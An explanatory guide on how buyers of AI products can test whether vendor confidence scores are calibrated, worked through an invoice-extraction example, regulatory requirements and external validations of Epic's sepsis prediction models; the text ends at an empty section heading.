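# How buyers of AI products can check whether the vendor's confidence scores are calibrated

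## What calibration means and what a buyer can observe

Many AI products give each output a confidence score, a number that indicates how reliable the output is. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the outputs are right, so that about 80% of the outputs scored 80% are right. Buyers often use the scores to decide which outputs to act on and which to pass to staff. The vendor usually keeps the model, code and training data private, so the buyer has to check the scores without them.

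Suppose a firm buys software to read its incoming invoices. For each invoice, the software returns several fields, such as the supplier's name, the date and the total, with a confidence score for each. Clerks have so far checked every field against the invoice, but the firm would like them to skip any field scored at 98% or more.

Vendors differ in what they say a confidence score means. In the sample output in AWS's *Analyzing Invoices and Receipts*, an amount of $55.64 has a confidence of 99.85. AWS's *Best Practices* for the same product says that the score is the probability that a prediction is correct, and that business processes involving financial decisions might need a threshold of 90% or higher. Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores* similarly says that a field scored 0.95 is likely correct 19 times out of 20, and that customers can use the score to accept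 a field automatically or flag it for a person. But Ragsdale's *Introducing Confidence Scores* tells customers of the document reader LandingAI that its score is "not a probability of correctness" and serves only to rank outputs.

Whether the firm's plan saves money depends on whether fields scored at 98% are right about 98% of the time. Suppose a check costs 50 cents and correcting a missed error costs $25. Skipping the check saves money on average when the chance of an error is below 0.50/25, or 2%. If fields scored at 98% are right only 90% of the time, each skipped check saves 50 cents but adds an average of $2.50 in correction costs.

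### The definition

Write Y = 1 if a field is right and Y = 0 if it is wrong. The scores are calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | score = p) = p

for every value p that the software gives out. In words: gather all the fields that have the same score, and the share of them that are right equals the score. Y is the label, meaning the recorded true outcome against which the deployer checks an output. For an invoice field, a clerk produces the label by comparing the extracted value with the page.

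The firm's rule covers all scores of 98% or higher. If the scores are calibrated, the share of correct fields in that whole group equals the group's average score, which is at least 98%. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey of the theory, explains that someone who decides on the basis of a calibrated forecast alone can work out a threshold from their own costs, exactly as if the forecast were the best possible one. The forecaster doesn't need to know those costs.

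Calibration is a property of groups of fields, so a buyer can learn little about it from a single mistake. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a team at the Singapore bank OCBC, describes a payment document on which one of Google's Gemini models returned the wrong company as the billed customer, with a confidence of 0.988. Even a calibrated score of 0.988 goes with a wrong answer about once in 83 fields, so the buyer has to check many fields before drawing a conclusion. Similarly, Gopalan and Hu point out that two forecasters can give a 60% and a 30% chance of rain for the same day and both be calibrated, because each figure averages over a different set of days.

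### Accuracy and ranking are separate matters

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are right. Software that gets only 70% of fields right can still be perfectly calibrated if its scores match how often it is right at each level of confidence. Accurate software can also be poorly calibrated. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a pilot on credit card statements from a single issuer, where the software extracted the three target fields almost without error but its average field confidence was only 0.781. The paper presents this as deliberate caution. It would still be a fault for a deployer who has clerks check every field scoring below 98%, because they would check many fields that didn't need it.

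Discrimination is how well a score ranks right outputs above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026) defines it for extracted fields as the chance that a randomly chosen correct field has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score that ranks fields no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and one that puts every correct field above every wrong field has an AUC of 1. Two small examples show how much a score's discrimination and calibration can differ.

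In the first, the software gets 95% of the firm's fields right and attaches "95%" to every one of them. This score is always the base rate, which is the share of all cases in a population that have the outcome, here the share of fields that are right. The score is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless to the firm because it doesn't help clerks decide which fields to check, and its AUC is 0.5. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that, on all the calibration measures known before their own, replacing a set of predictions with their average never increases the measured error. A vendor that replaced its scores with their average could therefore look better on a calibration test while selling a less informative product.

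The second example halves every value of a calibrated score, so fields at 98% drop to 49% and fields at 60% drop to 30%. The order of the fields and the AUC stay the same. But the fields now marked 49% are still right 98% of the time, and no field reaches the firm's threshold anymore.

The same split appears in real products. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) compared ways of scoring fields that the language model GPT-4o had read from invoices. Kumar's own score, which combines 40 signals, ranked the fields better than the simpler method of asking the model five times and counting how often the answers agreed, with an AUC of 0.928 against 0.744. But the simpler method had the lower expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated and observed frequency, at 0.075 against 0.199. After Kumar fitted a correction to the 40-signal score on labelled fields, its ECE fell to 0.034 while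 its AUC barely moved, to 0.926. The test had only 267 fields, so the exact figures are rough, but as the halving example would suggest, a correction can repair calibration while leaving the ranking almost unchanged.

Poor ranking is the harder fault to fix. Jin and colleagues tested the confidence that two models gave for their own answers, and the AUC was between 0.54 and 0.74 across three sets of documents. When they looked for a threshold that would keep errors among the accepted fields to 10%, at most 7% of fields could skip review, and in most settings far fewer. The models got between 52% and 64% of fields right by the bank's strict matching rules. Rescaling scores with so little ranking power would mostly push them towards those accuracy rates, well below any threshold a finance department would accept.

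In a well-known case from medicine, buyers who compared two models only on ranking would have chosen badly. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes the models, which predict a patient's 10-year risk of cardiovascular disease and were tested on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC than QRISK2 (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while QRISK2 would select 110.

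### Calibrated for whom

The P in the definition is a probability over some population of cases. If the population changes, a score can stop being calibrated even though the software stays the same.

Suppose that, across all of the vendor's customers, nine in ten of the fields scored at 98% come from printed invoices and the rest from handwritten ones. If the printed fields are right 99% of the time and the handwritten fields 89%, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 89% = 98%, so the vendor can truthfully say that its 98% scores are calibrated across its customers. But if the invoice firm's suppliers are mostly small tradesmen who write their bills by hand, the firm would see accuracy close to 89%, or about 11 errors per hundred skipped checks instead of the two it had planned for.

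Nobody has been dishonest in this example. The vendor's figure is an average over its customers, and the deployer is not an average customer. Gopalan and Hu list this among the basic limits of calibration: it gives guarantees only on average over the whole population, and a small group inside that population can be badly off without moving the total much. (A deployer can also differ from the vendor's other customers in its base rate, which disturbs calibration in its own way.)

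Calibration can differ greatly between sites. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) discusses a model that predicts hospital deaths among COVID-19 patients. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries and compared the ratio of observed to predicted deaths, which is 1 if the predictions are right on average. From the spread across the groups, the expected range for a new site was 0.23 to 1.89. A hospital that adopted the model might therefore see anywhere from about a quarter of the predicted deaths to nearly twice as many. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local study before any hospital uses a model. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* likewise argues that nobody can validate a model without specifying where and how it will be used.

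A product's confidence scores can be calibrated on one set of cases and not on another. The deployer needs to know whether they are calibrated on the deployer's own cases, and the vendor often has no data on those.

### What the deployer can see

The deployer of a black-box product, one whose user sees what goes in and what comes out but nothing in between, still holds a good deal of information:

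- the inputs, here the invoices themselves, along with facts the software may never have received, such as how long the supplier has been on the books or which office scanned the page
- the outputs, meaning the value the software returned for each field
- the scores, although Microsoft notes that not every field comes with one
- the outcomes that come to light later, through a clerk's check, a supplier's complaint or an audit
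- sometimes a version number for the model

To use confidence scores, a deployer has to keep them with the outputs they describe. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a record for every extracted field that includes the document and page, the text exactly as printed, the interpreted value, the confidence and the model version. If the software gives no confidence, the record should mark it as unavailable rather than zero, because a zero would be a score the vendor never gave.

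The deployer can't see the model's weights (the numbers set by training), the data it was trained on, or how the software arrives at a score. Scoring methods vary more than buyers might expect. A "98%" may be a number that a language model wrote when the vendor's prompt told it to rate its own confidence. It may also come from the probabilities the model gave to each fragment of text as it produced the answer, or from a second model that uses print quality and the value's position on the page. The deployer can't tell which method was used, because each one shows up as a number next to a field.

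### Scores and labels are enough in principle

The definition of calibration involves only the score and the label, and none of the hidden items. As Hartline and colleagues state formally, calibration depends only on the joint distribution of predictions and outcomes, so anyone who knows that distribution can determine whether a predictor is calibrated without the inputs or the model. In practice, the deployer collects pairs of scores and labels. If 900 of 1,000 fields scored at 98% are right, the score is too high on this firm's invoices, however the software computed it. A finite sample has sampling error, which more pairs would reduce but inspecting the code would not.

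The pairs should come from a holdout, which is a set of labelled cases kept aside for testing and not used to build or adjust the model. Otherwise the model may score well on them just because it was fitted to them.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, call this situation "prediction-only access". They show that pairs of scores and labels alone are enough to define perfect calibration, but give only an approximate measure of how far a faulty score is from the nearest calibrated one. An exact measure would also require the inputs. The deployer has the inputs, so it can also look for faults that cancel out in the average. Vashistha and Farahi (2025), in *I-trustworthy Models*, build a test for such faults that uses each case's score, its label, and whatever features the tester cares about, including ones the model didn't use. The invoice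 firm could run this test by supplier type or by scanning office without asking the vendor for anything.

Buyers can't measure calibration without labels. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) gives a short proof. Imagine two worlds with the same invoices, extracted values and scores. Fields scored at 98% are right 98% of the time in one world and 70% of the time in the other. Someone without labels sees identical data in both worlds and must give the same estimate of the calibration error, so in at least one world the estimate is off by at least half the difference between the two true errors. More computing power doesn't help, nor does a second AI model that judges the answers without access to the truth. Wang extends the argument to people with full access to the model's internals, who still need fresh labelled cases. Internals help only if they narrow the possible kinds of miscalibration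 down to a few adjustable numbers.

This is a worst-case result, and access to internals can still be useful. A deployer that could read the training data might find that it contained no handwritten invoices, which would be a good reason to expect problems with them. The deployer would still have to label some handwritten invoices to measure how serious those problems were.

Labels are fairly easy for the invoice firm to get, because its clerks have been producing them all along. Jin and colleagues make the same observation about banks, which hold large stocks of approved documents and have to sample-check processed items anyway. Elsewhere the correct answer is known late or only for some cases, and three fields have decades of experience dealing with this. In property valuation, mortgage lenders compare computer estimates of a home's value, and their error ranges, with the price at which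 the home later sells. In lending, banks compare the stated chance that borrowers will fail to repay with how many do fail, usually a year later. In clinical prediction, hospitals and researchers compare the risks a model assigns to patients with what happens to them. However, *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of heart surgery models, notes that studies of machine-learning models in medicine still leave out calibration more often than any other measure.

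## Turning a vendor's score into a claim that can be tested

Labels help only if the deployer knows what event the score refers to, and many scores don't refer to one. *Turning Confidence into Clarity* (Chrisman Commentary, 2026) describes this problem in mortgage lending, where one provider of automated home valuations might return a confidence of "92", another a "B" and another "High". Suppose a home valued at $400,000 with a score of 92 sells for $340,000. Nobody can tell from that sale, or from a thousand more, whether the 92 was wrong, because it isn't the probability of any defined event. Mortgage firms have since agreed on a Common Confidence Score, which refers to the event that the estimate is within 10% of the home's market value.

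A calibration claim is a vendor's statement, explicit or implied, that its scores are calibrated for a given event and population. If the vendor leaves parts of the claim unspecified, the deployer has to specify them, preferably with the vendor's agreement and before anyone sees the results.

### The parts of a testable claim

For the invoice firm, a complete claim might read:

> This claim covers the fields that version 4.2, at its default settings, reads from this firm's supplier invoices between January and March. Of the fields scored at 98% or more, clerks find within 30 days that at most 3% differ from the invoice under the firm's matching rules. At least 60% of the fields the firm requests get a score of 98% or more.

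The event is that a value matches the invoice, so the firm needs to define what counts as a match. If the invoice has "Müller & Sons Ltd" and the software returns "Muller & Sons", a clerk who only needs to find the supplier would accept it, but a strict character-by-character comparison would count it as wrong. The same scores could be calibrated under one rule and not the other. The firm may also want separate claims for names and totals, since a total that is ten times too high does more damage than a missing "Ltd".

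A claim of "accuracy" alone doesn't show such differences. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an app claimed to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could be about as accurate across the whole population.

The population here is the firm's own supplier invoices, including the handwritten ones. The vendor may want to exclude handwriting or bad scans, but the exclusion is useful to the firm only if it can recognise those invoices before relying on a score.

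The time horizon matters a lot when a score predicts a future event. A borrower with a 2% chance of default each year has about a 6% chance over three years, so a vendor and a lender with different periods in mind can disagree by a factor of about three on the same loan. The horizon matters little for invoices, because the right answer is already on the page.

The claim specifies a version because a vendor that hosts its own software can replace the model overnight. It also specifies the settings because the deployer may change the scores too, for example by sending images at a lower resolution or rewriting the instructions it gives a language model.

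The product may also leave some fields blank. Suppose the firm requests 1,000 fields and the software leaves 200 blank. Of the 800 values it returns, 784 are right. That is 98% of the answers but 78.4% of the fields, and a vendor could truthfully advertise the first figure. Blank fields have no score, so they don't enter a calibration test. A vendor could also meet the 3% limit by giving almost no fields a score of 98%, which the 60% minimum in the claim prevents. The matching rules should also cover cases where a blank is the right answer, such as invoices that have no tax number.

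### From each kind of score to a claim

| What the product returns | Example | What the buyer needs in order to test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 0.98 | The event and the population |
| Error range | $400,000, plus or minus 8% | The share of cases in which the true value should fall inside the range |
| Ordinal score | 731 out of 1,000 | A mapping from scores to probabilities |
| Grade | "High" | A frequency, or a minimum frequency, for each grade |
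| Verbal confidence | "I'm fairly certain" | A frequency for each phrase |

An error range of plus or minus 8% on a predicted sale price can be tested only if the vendor states what share of sales should fall inside it. Without that share, any number of sales outside the range would be compatible with the claim. If the vendor adds that the 8% is one standard deviation and that the errors follow a normal curve, about 68% of sale prices should fall inside the range, and the deployer can count how many do.

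An ordinal score only ranks cases. The deployer can test the ranking straight away, but testing calibration requires a mapping from scores to probabilities. Dividing a score of 731 by 1,000 doesn't produce a probability, and a score isn't a probability just because it runs from 0 to 1. Some vendors supply a table that maps scores to error rates, such as 2% for scores from 700 to 750, and the deployer can test that table as the vendor's claim. If the vendor promises only a ranking, as LandingAI does, the deployer can build a table from some of its own labelled cases and test it on others. A bad result would then show a fault in the deployer's table, not a broken promise by the vendor.

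Grades are simpler to handle. "At least 97% of the fields marked High are correct" is a good claim, although the deployer can't use it to tell which of those fields are more likely to be wrong.

### Setting the tolerance from the decision

No product's scores are exactly calibrated, so the claim needs a tolerated gap. The decision determines how large the gap can be.

Suppose the invoice firm's clerks get a raise, and a check now costs 75 cents instead of 50. A missed error still costs $25, so skipping checks saves money if fewer than 0.75/25, or 3%, of the skipped fields are wrong. The vendor states an error rate of 2% for the fields that clerks would skip, so skipping still saves money if the actual rate is less than one percentage point higher than stated.

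| True error rate | Average result per skipped check | Result over 100,000 fields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% (as stated) | Gain of 25 cents | Gain of $25,000 |
| 2.3% | Gain of 17.5 cents | Gain of $17,500 |
| 5% | Loss of 50 cents | Loss of $50,000 |

At an error rate of 2.3%, the firm gains less than it hoped but should still skip the checks, while at 5% it should keep them. Any extra fee for the scores reduces the saving, so a fee of 10 cents per field lowers the break-even error rate to 2.6%.

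For this decision, only overconfident scores matter much. If just 1% of the skipped fields are wrong, the firm is better off than it expected, though it might have been able to skip more. A lender that sets interest rates from a stated chance of default has to worry about errors in both directions, because overstating the risk drives away good borrowers and understating it leads to losses.

The tolerance should apply to the cases that the decision affects, whereas a summary figure such as the ECE averages over all cases. Suppose a tenth of the firm's fields score 98% or more, those fields are wrong 5% of the time instead of 2%, and every other score is exact. The ECE is 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003, which would look excellent, but the firm would lose an average of 50 cents on every check it skipped.

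The firm should write down its limit before testing. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which proposes a method for finding gaps in documentation under the European Union's AI Act, faults a vendor that measures performance but sets no absolute limit, or that describes its system only as "better than baseline". The limit is easy to find for invoices because the costs are in dollars. In melanoma detection, somebody has to weigh missed cancers against false alarms, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue is a value judgement rather than a technical matter.

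The parties should also agree on who has the burden of proof when the sample is small. If clerks find 4 errors in 100 fields, the true error rate could easily be 2% or 8%. The vendor will want the claim to stand unless the data clearly refute it, but the firm will want clear evidence for it before skipping any checks.

### What to ask and what to put in the contract

Before signing, a deployer can ask the vendor:

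- What event does the score refer to? Is it a probability of that event or only a ranking?
- On whose cases did you check the scores, when, and how many cases were there?
- Who decided which outputs were right, and by what rules?
- Do your figures include the cases where the product gave no answer?
- Which version and settings do the figures describe, and how often do you change them?
- What error rate did you find above the threshold we plan to use, and on cases like ours?

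A vendor may acceptably answer that its score only ranks cases, in which case the deployer doesn't need to test whether the score is calibrated. Banks are probably used to such questions, because US supervisory guidance on models has long covered models bought from vendors.

The contract should let the deployer test the product on its own cases and publish the results. Some software licences forbid customers from publishing performance results, so each buyer has to repeat work that others have already done. The vendor should also give notice before it changes the model or the way it computes scores, ideally early enough for the deployer to run both versions on the same cases. Every output should come with its score and a version number, in a form the deployer can store, because old scores may be impossible to recover once the vendor has withdrawn the model.

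The contract also needs a remedy if the claim fails, and a refund of the fee may not be enough. With a fee of 10 cents and a true error rate of 5%, the invoice firm loses 60 cents per skipped check, so a refund would cover a sixth of its loss. A right to cancel would protect the firm better, as would a term requiring the vendor to pay for manual checks until the scores pass. Few vendors are likely to accept unlimited liability, so the firm should start with a small share of its invoices and find out early whether the claim holds.

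### The Pieces settlement

In 2024 the Texas attorney general used the state's deceptive trade practices law to examine accuracy claims made by Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company. Pieces sells hospitals a generative AI product that summarises patients' condition and treatment for staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving it patient data in real time. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output.

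In a September 2024 press release, the Texas Attorney General said that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. The release gives no alternative error rate. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its rate. The settlement therefore does not establish how often the product made severe errors.

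The advertised rate describes the product as a whole rather than single outputs, but it needs the same parts as a calibration claim. It depends on who decides which errors are severe and on the unit in which errors are counted. In a press release about its first million summaries, Pieces Technologies counted errors per summary. Because a summary contains many statements, the same errors would give a much lower rate per statement. A hospital would also have had trouble checking the advertised rate because it was so low. If the true rate had been 1 in 10,000, ten times the advertised limit, a hospital that reviewed 10,000 summaries would still have had a 37% chance of finding no severe errors.

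WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) reports that, for five years, Pieces must disclose what any metric it advertises for its generative AI products means and how it calculated the figure, unless an independent auditor's findings support the claim. Pieces may not misrepresent its products' accuracy or its testing methods. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations and the type of data or models it used in training. The agreement included no fine, according to HIPAA Journal. The disclosures should help a hospital work out what to test, but WilmerHale's summary doesn't mention a right for hospitals to run tests or any compensation for hospitals, so a hospital would still need to get both by contract.

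### What the EU AI Act will require

European Union law will require vendors of "high-risk" AI systems to disclose some of this information. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes a system as high-risk if it serves a listed use in an area such as education, law enforcement or public services, or if it is part of a regulated product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as an MRI scanner. Software that reads invoices would probably not qualify as high-risk.

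The EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", and its instructions for use must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it (European Commission, *Article 15*). The instructions must also describe any foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups (European Commission, *Article 13*). Neither article mentions calibration. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that the act uses "accuracy" as an umbrella term for how well a system does its job and prescribes no particular metric.

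A vendor might therefore declare only an AUC, which does not measure calibration. A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), advises vendors to document a model's confidence in its results, but its example, a system that estimates how likely a complaint is to be false, uses the AUC as the metric. Deployers may find another part of Article 13 more useful, because it requires, where applicable, information that enables them to interpret the output. It is hard to see how anyone could interpret a score of 0.98 without knowing what event it refers to.

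According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must also monitor the system using the vendor's instructions, so they have little to monitor if those instructions are vague. Deployers who have reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the vendor and the authorities and suspend its use. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following their sector's governance rules.

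Deployers must also keep the system logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for some calibration tests. If a hospital deleted its logs after six months, it could not check predictions of one-year risk, because the scores would be gone before the outcomes were known.

None of these duties applies yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but vendors and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation's reasons for these dates include delays in preparing technical standards. The standard on accuracy is at an early stage. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*,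 a project page from the German standards body, gives its starting date as 4 August 2026. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect such standards to deal mainly with procedure and leave the acceptable error rate to vendors, so a buyer who wants a particular limit will probably still have to negotiate it.

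## Why the vendor's own validation does not settle the question: evidence from hospitals

Vendors often answer a buyer's questions with a validation report, which describes how the product performed on cases with known outcomes. Even in an honest report, those cases come from outside the buyer's organization. Some of the best evidence on how much this matters comes from US hospitals that tested a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early.

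The tool comes from Epic Systems, which had 41% of the US inpatient market for health record software in 2025. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and it alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

### Reading a validation report

A buyer should first check whose cases the vendor used to train and test its model. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* that Epic trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals and then offers the models to all its customers. Epic's performance figures for its first sepsis model came from three sites.

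The date of a validation matters too, because patients, treatments and record-keeping change. More than 100 organisations were still using the 2018 model in August 2025 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). By then, a validation done at its release would have been about seven years old.

The report should also define the outcome. Doctors have no single test for sepsis, so researchers infer it from hospital records. Most recent studies use a definition called Sepsis-3, which requires signs of organ failure around the time of a suspected infection. Epic built its first model on a different definition that relied on lactic acid values, as Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) note in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. A hospital that uses Sepsis-3 would be testing that model on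 an event it wasn't built to predict.

Reports can also differ in their unit of analysis. The sepsis tool can produce hundreds of scores for one patient, and a report may count each patient once or count every score.

Finally, the buyer should check whether the vendor measured calibration at all. Epic's documentation lists its models' AUC, which only measures how well they rank patients by risk. A Dutch sepsis model also ranked patients well but was poorly calibrated. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* reports that the model had an AUC of 0.84 on 440 patients at a teaching hospital, but 1.5 times as many patients had sepsis as it predicted.

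### When the outcome is rarer at the new site

Suppose 10% of patients at the vendor's test sites had the outcome, but only 5% do at the buyer's hospital. If all else is equal, a patient with a stated risk of 30% has a true risk of about 17%.

The calculation uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

true odds = stated odds × (odds at the new site ÷ odds at the vendor's sites)

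1. The odds of the outcome are 10/90 = 0.111 at the vendor's sites and 5/95 = 0.053 at the new one. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.474.
2. A stated risk of 30% is odds of 30/70 = 0.429.
3. Multiplying the two gives 0.429 × 0.474 = 0.203.
4. Converting back to a probability gives 0.203/1.203 = 16.9%.

Counting patients gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 patients at the vendor's sites, 100 have the outcome and 900 don't. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 get a score of 30%, and 30 of those have the outcome. Out of 1,000 patients at the new hospital, half as many have the outcome, so 15 patients with the outcome get that score instead of 30. The other 950 don't have the outcome, and about 74 of them get that score, up from 70 at the vendor's sites. The true risk for patients who score 30% at the new hospital is then 15/89, or 17%.

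The same correction turns a stated 5% into 2.4% and a stated 80% into 65%. As with the halved invoice scores, the AUC stays the same, so a hospital could reproduce the vendor's AUC exactly and still find every stated risk too high.

"All else equal" is a strong assumption that patients with the outcome get the same spread of scores at both sites, and so do patients without it. This might not hold if the new hospital has fewer cases because its patients are younger. If the model already takes age into account, it will give those patients lower scores, and a stated 30% may still be right. Correcting it to 17% would then make it worse. Buyers who know only the two base rates can't tell whether the assumption holds, so they should check the correction against their own labelled cases.

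### Differences that the correction does not repair

Hospitals can also differ in their mix of cases, which can affect how well the model ranks patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues think version 2 of Epic's model is better at detecting infections patients already have when they arrive than those that develop in hospital. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where 60% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, the AUC was 0.92. At the University of Michigan, where 39% did, it was 0.82. Other differences between the hospitals may have contributed, but correcting for the base rate could not close the gap, because it doesn't change how the model ranks patients.

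A different outcome definition changes which patients count as cases, but the correction can adjust only for the total number of cases.

Hospitals also record data differently. Version 2 can't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a complete blood count, and some hospitals get those results faster than others. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis before they had a usable score, which removed 10% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Georgia but 30% at Michigan. The published AUCs don't cover these patients, and the product couldn't have warned anyone about them.

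### The first version of Epic's model

*External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients* (Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues, 2021) tested version 1 of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patel and colleagues report that the study found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold of 6, the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

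Results also varied within a single hospital network. A 2023 study by Lyons and colleagues covered about 807,000 admissions at nine hospitals in the network. The AUC ranged by hospital from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72.

Another Michigan study, by Kamran and colleagues in 2024, used the same threshold and found almost the same AUC, 0.62. But only 8% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 12% in the earlier study. The base rate was also lower, at 4.9% instead of 6.6%. Adjusting the 12% for this difference with the odds calculation gives about 9%, so the lower base rate could account for most of the drop, although the studies may have differed in other ways.

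Ostermayer and colleagues tested version 1 in two public emergency departments in Houston, using 145,885 visits from 2023. The model raised an alert in 7,183 visits, and in 550 of those the patient developed sepsis within six hours. By this standard, 7.6% of the alerts were right, and the model caught 14.7% of the sepsis cases. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

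All of these figures measure ranking or the alerts at one threshold. Ostermayer and colleagues don't report calibration. Wong and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that several outside studies found version 1 poorly calibrated, but give no numbers. They suggest that version 1 may have performed poorly partly because it used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the model could score well in testing while giving doctors little new information.

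### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. This version uses the Sepsis-3 definition, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees for those figures, which suggests that a vendor's results can be hard for outsiders to find.

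Their own study covered 227,091 hospital encounters (emergency visits or stays) at four US health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. All four had first adjusted the model to their own patients. The researchers collected scores as the model produced them in daily use, then checked which patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria. To compare sites, they found the score threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

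| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC, one result per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC, every score, sepsis within 4 hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

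This time, the study's results were fairly close to Epic's figures. Version 2 also ranked patients better at all four sites than version 1, whose AUCs there ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. However, the alerts were live during the study and may have influenced which patients doctors tested and treated.

The thresholds differ so much that a hospital can't safely copy one from elsewhere. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own 14, it would have missed many more cases. A higher score also doesn't always mean a higher risk when the scores come from different hospitals. Encounters that reached 35 at MetroHealth involved sepsis less often than those that reached 29 in Oregon.

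The study gives much less information about calibration. Wong, Currey and colleagues drew calibration plots for each site but put them in a supplement, and the article itself gives no calibration figures. The study also can't show how the model would perform without local adjustment.

### One result per patient, or every score

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 without local adjustment at three Boston-area hospitals. Doctors didn't see the model's scores during the test. Across 31,951 hospitalisations, the AUC was 0.86 when the researchers counted each patient once, using the highest score, but 0.62 when they assessed scores throughout the stay. At a threshold of 25, 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis, but in the second analysis only about 4% of alerts were correct, or about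 24 false alerts for every true one.

The first method, which counts each patient once, is more favorable to the model. If a patient's score stays above the threshold for the five days before sepsis begins, that patient counts as one success. But the model produced 480 scores in that time, one every 15 minutes, and if an alert is right only when sepsis follows within eight hours, 448 of them were false alarms.

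The first method also uses different time windows for patients with and without sepsis. For those who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours before it began, which discards earlier false alarms. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay. Their median stay was only 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm.

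Many hospitals mute alerts for a while after one fires. When the researchers simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC fell to 0.53, little better than chance. They think early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been useful.

Measured calibration also depends on whether the test uses every score or only each patient's highest score. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of developing a condition in the morning. By the afternoon, new test results raise the risk to 40% for 50 of them and lower it to zero for the rest. If 20 of the patients at 40% develop the condition and none of the others do, the scores were perfectly calibrated at both times. But the patients' highest scores are 40% for half of them and 20% for the other half, an average of 30%, while only 20% developed the condition. Someone who tested only the highest scores would wrongly conclude that the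 model overestimates risk.

A buyer should pick the unit that matches how its staff will use the scores. If nurses have to respond to every alert, the hospital needs to know how often an alert is right. Counting each patient once makes more sense if the first alert only puts the patient on a watch list. For a calibration test, the hospital should use every score, or scores from a fixed time such as six hours after arrival, and define the period in which the outcome must occur. Version 2's score isn't a probability, as Tuttle and colleagues point out, so the hospital would first have to build a table that maps scores to risks. Their study doesn't report calibration.

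### Epic's other tools

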